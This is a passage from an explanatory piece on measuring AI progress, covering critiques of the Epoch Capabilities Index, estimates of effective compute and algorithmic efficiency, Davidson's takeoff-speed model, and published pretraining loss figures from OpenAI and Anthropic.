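The distances between models do depend on the assumption that Lewis objects to, though, which is the logistic curve. Suppose three models score 50%, 88% and 99% on one test. On the logistic curve, the gap between the second and third models is 1.3 times the gap between the first and second. Test designers sometimes use the cumulative form of the bell curve instead, which looks almost the same on a graph but makes the two gaps about equal. Benchmark data can rarely show which curve is right.

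Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem for the overall picture. ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so the chart would look much the same using only the ranks. The objection is stronger against comparisons of individual steps, such as whether one release was a bigger advance than another.

He worries more about the assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from being shifted or stretched. The method needs this assumption to distinguish a real speed-up from a change in the tests. Without it, the method can only rank the models, as in Mokken scaling, a form of IRT that assumes little more than that abler test-takers do better. The tests may not have stayed alike, because designers build each new benchmark around what current models can nearly do. If AI progress were slowing down while new tests became sensitive to ever smaller differences,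 a slightly wrong curve could make the slowdown look like a straight line.

Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. The equation allows for steeper slopes, so they aren't a flaw in themselves. But the ratio rose to about 2 when he switched off regularization, a penalty that keeps estimates from becoming extreme. If 2 is closer to the truth, the penalty makes recent progress look faster than it was, just as choosing a slope of 1 for the hard test made C look stronger. He suggests that such distortion may explain part of the apparent acceleration in 2024. Epoch AI has since changed how it fits the index, although its new method also pulls slopes towards a common value.

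Educational testers have had the same problem with vertical scaling, which means linking tests for different school years to measure how much children learn. Depending on the method, pupils' learning seems to speed up or slow down as they get older, and the data give little indication of which is right. Testers have this problem even though they have much more data. A test for people may draw on hundreds of questions, each tried on thousands of test-takers, whereas the ECI draws on about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, by Lewis's count.

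### The choice of tests

The index also depends on which subjects the tests cover. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Adding hard coding tests would raise the scores of models that are especially good at coding, such as Anthropic's, even if the models had not changed. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares Claude models' general scores with their scores on single-subject tests and finds the pattern in its title across most generations, though the gap in maths may be closing.

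A general index can miss a large change in one area, such as cybersecurity. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index includes almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI added 34 of them to build a separate Cyber ECI. In June 2026, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), that was more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find such flaws by itself.

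The subject versions can't show which field is advancing fastest, because Epoch AI scales all of them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. A model that scores 160 in maths and 155 on the general index is better at maths than other models with the same general score, but this doesn't mean that AI is further along in maths than in other subjects.

The ECI also depends on how people group questions into benchmarks, because it uses a model's average on each benchmark rather than its answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its weight. The average, in turn, depends on how the tester ran the model. On the mock AIME, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36% without extended reasoning and 78% with a large budget for it.

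A single number still summarizes benchmark scores surprisingly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, Ho and colleagues' equation accounts for an average of 81% of the variation in scores. Models that do well in one subject tend to do well in others, much as people who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on the rest. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two explanations. There may be a general ability behind the scores, or companies may work on many subjects at once, for example by buying training data for each. If the second explanation is right, a rising ECI is weak evidence for forecasts about work that no company is training its models to do.

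Using several numbers instead of one also causes problems. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* refits the index with four kinds of ability, but four of its ten runs settled on a different solution, which shifted its projected dates by a few months to years.

### What the index supports

Epoch AI and Lewis agree on more than the dispute suggests:

| Claim | Epoch AI | Lewis |
|---|---|---|
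| A model with a clearly higher ECI is more capable | Yes | Probably |
| A gain of 10 points is equally impressive anywhere on the scale | Yes, in theory | No, the assumed curve makes it so |
| A steeper trend means that AI is improving faster | Yes | Not without a reason to trust the spacing |
| A gain of 10 points has the same practical effect anywhere on the scale | No | No |

The disagreement over steeper trends matters most for takeoff. Lewis seems right that the index can't prove an acceleration in capability itself. But a change in its slope is still worth explaining, because the tests and fitting method are public, so people can check whether either caused it. Epoch AI itself says that an acceleration would be easier to interpret if it were clearer what the index measures.

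Noise would be a problem even if the assumed curve were perfect. Ho and colleagues simulated data in which capabilities suddenly began to grow twice as fast, and their method usually detected the change within two or three months. When they simulated data with no acceleration, the method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the conditions. They recommend treating a detected acceleration as a reason to investigate. This caution applies directly to a safety policy that takes effect when progress doubles in speed.

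The news site ProPakistani reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had set a record of 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. GPT-6 Astra has since reached 166. The top score rose 11 points in the ten months from GPT-5 to Fable 5, in line with the trend of about 14 points a year since late 2024. GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4 and came out 29 months later. At 14 points a year, another gain of that size would take about 21 months.

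A lead of one point means very little. In the scores behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which run to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first at 154, with a plausible range of about 152 to 158. GPT-5.2 ranked third at 152, with an overlapping range of 149 to 157. Scores also change when Epoch AI adds tests and refits the index. OpenAI's o1 hasn't changed since December 2024, but it has scored 141, 142 and 143 in different versions of the index, so a comparison over time should use scores from a single version.

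## Measuring progress with effective compute

A test score has a maximum, but the amount of calculation that goes into a model doesn't. Effective compute takes that calculation as the capability measure and adjusts it for better methods:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Researchers count training compute in FLOP (floating-point operations). Algorithmic efficiency is how many times more compute a model would have taken to train with the methods of a reference year. If a developer spends 10²⁵ FLOP on a model that would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP with 2020 methods, the efficiency is 10 relative to 2020, and the effective compute, the product of the two, is 10²⁶ FLOP.

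### How researchers estimate efficiency

Researchers fix a level of performance and compare how much compute models from different times needed to reach it. If the compute needed halves, efficiency has doubled.

The simplest way to measure this progress is to plot the models that reached a given score with the least training compute and draw a line through them. Each line is often fitted to only a handful of models, which can produce absurd results. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of GPT-5, which came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 244 million times a year.

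The alternative is to fit one equation to many models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a known relationship between a model's prediction error L, its number of parameters N and the number of tokens D in its training text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model could remove, and A, B, α and β are constants. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. To represent better methods, Ho and colleagues let N and D count for a fixed percentage more each year, then fitted the equation to about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given error halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which is nearly a threefold gain in efficiency each year.

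From 2014 to 2023, this rate compounds to a gain of about 22,000-fold. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. But Ho and colleagues never observed a gain as large as 10,000-fold between actual models. Developers also adopted better methods while increasing their budgets, which makes their effects hard to separate.

Estimates from 2025 and 2026 differ even more:

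- *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a figure of about 6× a year, which comes from the benchmark-linking study behind the ECI.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the cheapest models to reach each level of a benchmark index. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies AI risk.
- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts the gain at about 1.6× a year when data and model size stay fixed.
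- The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that combined public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025 in small models. The gain was 1.57× a year.

MIRI's figure is high partly because catching up is easier than leading. A follower can use distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's abilities for about 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, and a company can't distil from a model that nobody has built yet.

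Efficiency varies between models even at a single date. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Progress shared across the industry over that period was equivalent to using 7.5 times more compute, but one company could train two models that differed more than 40-fold in efficiency. Physical compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold, far more than either of these figures.

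Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that give gains of about 3× to 4× a year. One of them, *The Price of Progress* (2025), measures the cost of running a model at a given benchmark score, not the cost of training it, so its figure can't confirm an estimate of training efficiency.

Epoch AI's guide gives a best guess of 10× a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×.

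### Gains that depend on scale

These yearly rates all assume that a better method multiplies compute by the same factor whether the model is small or large. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training small models with old and new components. At small scale, the innovations it tested, together with published estimates for others, accounted for a gain of less than 100 times, far less than 22,000.

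Most of the missing gain seems to come from methods that help more as compute grows. The main one is the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target for prediction error, and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the switch to an early Transformer multiplied compute efficiency by 352, a better balance between model size and data by 3.7, and everything else by 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360 times, much closer to the historical estimate. But this is a long extrapolation, since the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, as Epoch AI points out.

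If this is right, measured algorithmic progress can be steady even when nobody invents anything. Suppose a new method's advantage over an old one grows with the cube root of compute, and compute grows fourfold a year. The advantage then grows by 59% a year, because the cube root of 4 is 1.59. Efficiency rises exponentially when measured against the old method but stays flat when measured against the new one. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern with real methods, with efficiency rising 63% a year against the LSTM and not at all against a standard Transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes the mistake as confusing one method's growing lead with a stream of new methods.

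This matters for scenarios in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve the algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. If capability is algorithms (A) times training compute (T), nothing in the formula limits that process. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only until A reaches T. Capability then stalls at T² unless training compute grows. The paper also gives a reason to doubt this limit. Researchers may have found methods that suit large scales because they were scaling up, and with fixed compute they might have looked for different ones.

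The rate of efficiency growth can decide whether such a takeoff happens at all. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, simulated whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no extra chips or human researchers. It did in 49% of simulations overall, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. (Tadepalli uses "effective compute" for the computation that runs AI researchers, so those values don't belong on the same axis as training compute.)

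### Davidson's distance and speed

The best-known use of effective compute to forecast takeoff is a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It measures takeoff from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily do 100%. Takeoff in this model is therefore the approach to human level, and Davidson expected superintelligence to follow in less than a year.

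Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. The headline forecasts also require enough computation to run AI in place of all the people doing those tasks. Davidson admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving cars might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy.

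The model then treats takeoff like a journey:

takeoff time = distance ÷ average speed

The distance is how many times more effective compute the 100% system needs than the 20% system. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. He based one estimate on GPT-3, which took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2. He guessed that covering the distance might take two more improvements of that size, or about 90,000 times more compute. Comparisons of brain size and IQ suggested a distance of only about 100 times.

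As an example, take a gap of 10,000 times, with training compute growing fourfold a year and efficiency threefold.

1. Effective compute grows 4 × 3 = 12 times a year.
2. On a logarithmic scale, that is log₁₀ 12 = 1.08 powers of ten a year.
3. The gap is 4 powers of ten, so crossing it takes 4 ÷ 1.08 = 3.7 years.

Doubling the logarithmic growth rate to 2.16 powers of ten a year, or 144-fold annual growth, halves the crossing time to about 1.9 years. If the annual growth factor doubled instead, from 12 to 24, the crossing would still take 2.9 years.

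The table repeats the calculation with other efficiency estimates, first with compute growing fourfold a year and then with no growth in compute.

| Efficiency gain per year | Estimate from | Years to cross, compute growing 4× | Years to cross, compute fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | Gundlach | 5.0 | 19.6 |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, rounded | 3.7 | 8.4 |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.5 | 4.0 |
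| 60× | MIRI | 1.7 | 2.2 |

The last column assumes that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate without more compute, an assumption that the evidence on scale calls into question. The time needed also depends on the size of the gap. At 12-fold growth per year, a 10-fold gap takes 11 months to cross and a 100-million-fold gap takes 7.4 years.

Distance and speed also have to be measured with the same reference methods. Davidson's gap is in FLOP with 2020 methods, so dividing it by a growth rate measured against LSTMs would mix units, like dividing miles by kilometres per hour. Unlike the factor between miles and kilometres, the conversion factor between reference methods changes with scale.

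With his own inputs, Davidson first got about 8 years, based on an average speed of half an order of magnitude a year. In his full model, AI speeds up research on software and chips as it automates more tasks, and it makes the economy richer, so developers can afford larger training runs. This feedback cut the best-guess scenario to about 5 years. Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with randomly varied inputs, including the compute needed to train the 100% system with 2020 methods.

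| Median training requirement | 10th percentile | Median takeoff | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10³⁶ FLOP | 0.8 years | 2.9 years | 12.5 years |
| About 10³¹ FLOP | 0.5 years | 1.7 years | 6.1 years |

A lower requirement shortens takeoff in two ways. First, it limits the gap between 20% and 100%, which can't be larger than the gap between today's best model and 100%. Second, developers would reach the 20% point while their largest training runs still used a small share of the world's chips, so they could then speed up by using a larger share.

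Davidson's personal forecast allowed for sudden jumps and for practical delays that the model leaves out. Its median was 3 years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.3 years and a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

Davidson assumed that, before investment surged, efficiency would double every 2.5 years, or grow by about 1.3× a year. This now looks slow because it is below every estimate in the table, and a faster rate would shorten takeoff. But the model also treats every algorithmic improvement as extra effective compute, without the dependence on scale that Gundlach and colleagues found. Accounting for that dependence could lengthen takeoff.

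### Why a smooth line doesn't mean smooth progress

Effective compute has no built-in maximum, and its chart shows few jumps. Training budgets grow while chips and methods improve, so a setback in one doesn't necessarily stop the total from growing. But part of the smoothness is assumed, because the equation Ho and colleagues fitted makes efficiency grow by the same percentage every year and so can't show a sudden breakthrough. When they gave the Transformer a separate term, its arrival was equivalent to having about 7 times as much compute, or nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

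Effective compute can grow smoothly even if capabilities don't. Davidson's best-guess scenario puts the 20% system at 10³² FLOP and the 100% system at 10³⁶, with the tasks between them automated gradually. If AI instead stayed close to 20% until the last factor of ten, a chart of effective compute would look identical. But with effective compute growing twelvefold a year, nearly all the remaining automation would arrive in about 11 months. Davidson's model assumes continuous progress, but he gave about a 6% chance to a jump around human level worth more than ten years of earlier progress.

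Continuous progress can still be dangerously fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden steps but nobody would want to ski down.

### What effective compute counts badly

Post-training, including reinforcement learning, fits the measure poorly. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Physical compute fell while performance rose, so the efficiency term has to account for the whole gain. The size of that term depends on the test. On some science and maths benchmarks, early reasoning models performed as if they had been trained with roughly 10 times more compute, but this is little evidence of their value for other work. Epoch AI found too little public data on post-training compute to estimate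 a trend.

Computation at run time causes a similar problem, because using more of it can improve the performance of the same trained model. Davidson cites an OpenAI experiment on maths problems in which generating 100 solutions and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Generating the extra solutions did not change the model's effective training compute.

Better data also raises the efficiency term, so it can be mistaken for better algorithms. The Dwarkesh Podcast experiment separated the two at 10¹⁹ FLOP and found a 12-fold gain from data between 2019 and 2025, against 3.7-fold from model recipes. The distinction matters for forecasts because most of the data gains came from selecting better pages from the same collection of web text, and the gains from selection are limited. But automated researchers could readily test many ways of selecting data. The experiment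 may also overstate the role of data at the frontier, since small models have less capacity to spare for low-quality text.

Some new methods may not be equivalent to any amount of extra compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that algorithmic advances can enable qualitatively new capabilities as well as save compute. If no amount of compute would have produced some ability with 2020 methods, the effective compute of a model with that ability can't be expressed in 2020 FLOP. Davidson's framework rules this out by assuming that some amount of compute, however enormous, would have been enough.

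### What outsiders can observe

Outsiders can track physical compute fairly well. Anyone can estimate a model's pretraining compute if its developer publishes the model's size and the amount of training text. A model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens takes about 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Companies often keep these numbers secret, but researchers can also estimate compute from chips and spending. The figures below are all from Epoch AI. The length of training runs comes from a separate analysis, the two companies' spending from *Our latest work*, and the rest from *Trends in AI*.

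| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× |
| Cost of training | 3.5× |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× |
| Length of frontier training runs, since 2020 | 1.4× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× |

The first three rows are consistent, since 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, if training compute kept growing 5× a year until 2030, the largest models could use about 3,000 times as much compute as they did at the start of 2026.

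The other rows suggest this pace will be hard to keep up. Training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027. If nothing else changed, growth in training compute would then drop from 5× to about 3.6× a year. Leading companies can still claim a larger share of the world's chips, but Epoch AI expects their compute growth to eventually depend more directly on total chip production (*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*). If training compute grew only 2.5× a year and efficiency 3×, crossing a 10,000-fold gap in effective compute would take 4.6 years, compared with 3.4 years if training compute kept growing at today's 5×.

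Spending is an imperfect measure of training compute because companies also use chips for research and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how five leading developers divide their compute among these uses.

Efficiency is much harder for outsiders to measure. A company can train models with an old recipe and a new one at large scale and measure the difference before releasing anything. Outsiders usually have to wait for the new model, estimate its compute and then infer the efficiency from test scores. So if a takeoff came mainly from better algorithms on existing chips, outsiders would learn about the rise in effective compute late and measure it poorly.

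## Measuring progress with pretraining loss

Outsiders can rarely observe a developer's efficiency, but it affects how well the developer's models predict text. Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token of text it hasn't seen, measured after pretraining and before post-training. More compute, better algorithms and better data all lower it, so nobody has to estimate their contributions separately.

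AI companies long kept their loss figures secret, but OpenAI and Anthropic both published theirs in late 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, concludes that total training compute is now a far worse guide to capability than pretraining loss.

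### From predictions to a number

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the words so far and gives a probability to every possible next token. Suppose that each word is one token and that the model gives the actual words these probabilities:

| Text so far | Actual next word | Probability | Negative natural logarithm |
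|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 1/8 | 2.08 |
| I really | like | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| I really like | chocolate | 1/4 | 1.39 |

The average of the last column is 1.39, and this is the model's cross-entropy loss on the sentence. For a text of n tokens, the formula is

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(actual token)

A model that was certain of every token and always right would have a loss of zero. Confident mistakes raise the loss a lot, since a token the model gave a probability of 1% adds 4.6 to the sum, and one it gave 0.01% adds 9.2.

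Perplexity is e to the power L, which is 4 here. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so people also call it log-perplexity.

The same improvement can look small or enormous depending on which of these related numbers is charted. When loss falls from 0.91 to 0.76, a drop of 16%, the typical probability that the model gives to the right token (the geometric mean) rises from 40% to 47%. The probability of a whole 100-token passage is the product of 100 such probabilities, so it rises more than 3-million-fold.

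### The unknown floor

Even a perfect predictor couldn't know whether a stranger's sentence will end in "chocolate" or "coffee". The equation that Ho and colleagues used to estimate algorithmic progress, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, allows for this with the constant E, the loss that no model could remove. The rest, L − E, is the reducible loss. If developers increase model size and training data in balance, the equation simplifies to roughly

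L = E + k/C^γ

where C is compute and k and γ are constants. This is a scaling law. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same share of the reducible loss, which is 29% if γ is 0.15.

The floor, E, depends on the text, and nobody knows its value for the private code on which OpenAI tests its models. Researchers can estimate it by fitting the equation to many models, but curves with different floors can look alike until the models' losses get close to one of those floors. The table shows how much of the reducible loss three steps would remove under three assumed floors. The loss values are rounded figures for OpenAI's models.

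| Step | Floor 0.30 | Floor 0.60 | Floor 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (0.99 to 0.91) | 12% | 21% | 28% |
| GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra (0.91 to 0.76) | 25% | 48% | 71% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra to an unreleased model (0.76 to 0.73) | 7% | 19% | 50% |

The step to the unreleased model is a little over half as large as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 if the floor is 0.30, and nearly twice as large if the floor is 0.70. Which step was the bigger advance therefore depends on the choice of floor, even though the raw loss values are the same.

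The floor also affects any conversion from loss to compute. If γ is 0.15, reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 7 times as much compute with a floor of 0.30 and about 80 times as much with a floor of 0.60. These multiples are only illustrative, because someone who assumed a different floor would also fit a different γ. If a loss curve flattens, either progress has slowed or the models are approaching the floor, and the curve alone isn't enough to determine which.

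### OpenAI's figures

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, still thinks loss deserves a central place. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of text. Predicting text is equivalent to compressing it, because a good predictor can be used to give likely tokens short codes. At a loss of 0.91, a token takes 1.31 bits on average, and at 0.76 it takes 1.10. Pachocki considers how fast developers build better compressors key to understanding the course of AI.

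机器之心 lists more practical reasons from Pachocki. Loss sums up broad ability in one number and doesn't saturate as easily as a benchmark. It might give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for yet, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

Pachocki measured loss on code from OpenAI's own codebase. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* explains why such text is useful. Models trained on the internet have often seen public test questions or close copies of them, so a rising score may reflect memorization. OpenAI can keep its private code out of the training data.

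On this code, loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026. An unreleased model from the same month reached 0.73. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

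Several features of the measurement could have changed the shape of this curve. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for the change. The newer tokenizer's vocabulary is about twice as large, and a larger vocabulary usually cuts text into fewer, longer tokens, which are each harder to predict. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. An uncorrected change would therefore probably have hidden some improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It couldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI later switched to a tokenizer that cut the code into more tokens.

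Taylor and McCoy show how much tokenizers can matter and how to correct for them. They add up a model's loss over a whole text, then divide by the number of tokens that one reference tokenizer produces. Before the correction, Mixtral 8x7B has a perplexity of 4.10 on a set of Wikipedia articles and looks clearly better than Gemma 3 27B, at 4.74. But Mixtral's tokenizer cuts the articles into 11% more tokens than Gemma's does. After the correction, Gemma is slightly ahead, at 4.90 to Mixtral's 4.99.

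Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI also concedes it tested on a small amount of code. The small sample matters less than it would in a poll, because every model predicts the same text, but a few files that happen to resemble newer training data could still change the curve's slope. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. One possible cause is that developers now train on more code, which could lower loss on code without a matching gain elsewhere.

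Some evidence counts against that explanation. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the loss of the pretrained models behind 19 reasoning models on three mixtures of text: web pages, code and miscellaneous writing. Ivanov corrected for tokenizers and used only text newer than the models' training data. The models' losses on the three mixtures were closely correlated, and the choice of mixture hardly changed Ivanov's main result. These were open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so OpenAI's could still behave differently.

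### Equal loss, unequal ability

Pretraining loss excludes post-training by definition, so this omission can't be fixed the way a fault in the test text could. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write code or solve science problems. Two products built on the same pretrained model have the same loss, however differently the company trained them afterwards.

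Kaplan used OpenAI's models to illustrate the problem. The table lists their losses and their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, as 机器之心 reports them. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives matching figures for the first four models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
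| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while loss barely changed. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's own test text, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

GPT-4.5 is the most informative case because it is ahead of o3 on loss but behind it on the ECI. No monotone transformation can reverse that order, so loss and the ECI must be measuring partly different things. The ECI and METR's time horizons, by contrast, differ mostly in how they space the models.

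According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. Low loss is a good reason to expect a capable model, but a model with high loss may also be capable. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to the first Z in any text, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could be brilliant at everything else.

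Ivanov also estimated how quickly ability improves in practice when loss stays the same. The 19 open-weight models came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted an equation that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and the loss of its pretrained version. The equation accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, the score still rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models were gaining 13.3 points a year in total, so about 52% of their progress came without any improvement in loss.

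This is a better estimate than a comparison of three or four famous models, because it separates loss from release date across a wide range of sizes. But the confidence interval for that half runs from 35% to 75%. Ivanov also doubts that the result would carry over if companies had an agreed limit on loss and put all their effort into post-training instead.

### Two accelerations in different years

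Pretraining loss leaves out the gains from post-training, so it shows very little progress at OpenAI between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Mowshowitz infers that the company's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. Time horizons and the ECI both show a lot of progress over the same period. For example, o1's time horizon was ten times GPT-4's, although the two models had almost the same loss.

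The contrast is sharpest in the timing. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was flat. In 2026 the loss began to fall seven times as fast, but METR found no comparable acceleration in the ECI. The models in the previous table give a rough idea of the mismatch:

| Period | Fall in loss per year | Rise in Anthropic's ECI per year |
|---|---|---|
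| GPT-4o (May 2024) to o3 (April 2025) | 0.002 | 24 points |
| o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 0.089 | 17 points |

Each rate depends on only two models, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. Still, someone who saw only the loss column would conclude that progress had gone from almost nothing to very fast, while someone who saw only the index would conclude that it had slowed slightly.

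One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms, and that date is close to the bend in the curve. gw considers this the default explanation, though not an established one. Over the whole period from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by about 0.04 a year, roughly twice the pace before the bend and a quarter of the pace after it. If gw is right, the rapid decline in loss should end once OpenAI has used up its backlog of research.

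Anthropic's curve gives this some support. Anthropic tests on different text and in different units, so its loss values can't be compared with OpenAI's, but Faisal notes that the shapes of the curves can. In 机器之心's figures, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or 0.020 a year. It then fell to 0.225 for an internal model in November, or 0.043 a year. Anthropic's progress on loss thus roughly doubled in speed, a much smaller change than at OpenAI. A sevenfold acceleration across the industry should have shown up more strongly in both curves.

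METR has suggested that the mismatch with the ECI could also arise because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures one prediction at a time, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers a test question. If a new model is much better at each prediction but gains less than its predecessors did from writing at length, its test scores would rise less than expected from its loss. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

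Despite these problems, the two measures together are more useful than either alone, because they help locate the source of a gain. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that now extends into 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that the ECI's acceleration in 2024 happened only at OpenAI. Anthropic's models had a similar acceleration in late 2025. Many people credit this to AI agents helping with research, but nostalgebraist suspects it was the same boost from reinforcement learning, a year later.

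Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 in February 2025 to 0.250 in April 2026, so pretraining improved as well as reinforcement learning. If the gains had come from reinforcement learning alone, the loss should have stayed flat, as it did from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet. The drop doesn't show how much of the speed-up came from each source, or whether AI agents contributed to the better pretraining.

### From loss to abilities

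Loss might still be a reliable guide to what the pretrained model itself can do. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence. Du and colleagues trained models of different sizes on different amounts of text and tested them at many points in training. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whether they were small and trained for a long time or large and trained briefly. On some tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, models did no better than guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, and then they improved steadily. The threshold remained under smoother scoring rules.

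机器之心 reports that OpenAI has found something similar in newer models: as their loss falls, they can complete more tasks without first writing out their reasoning.

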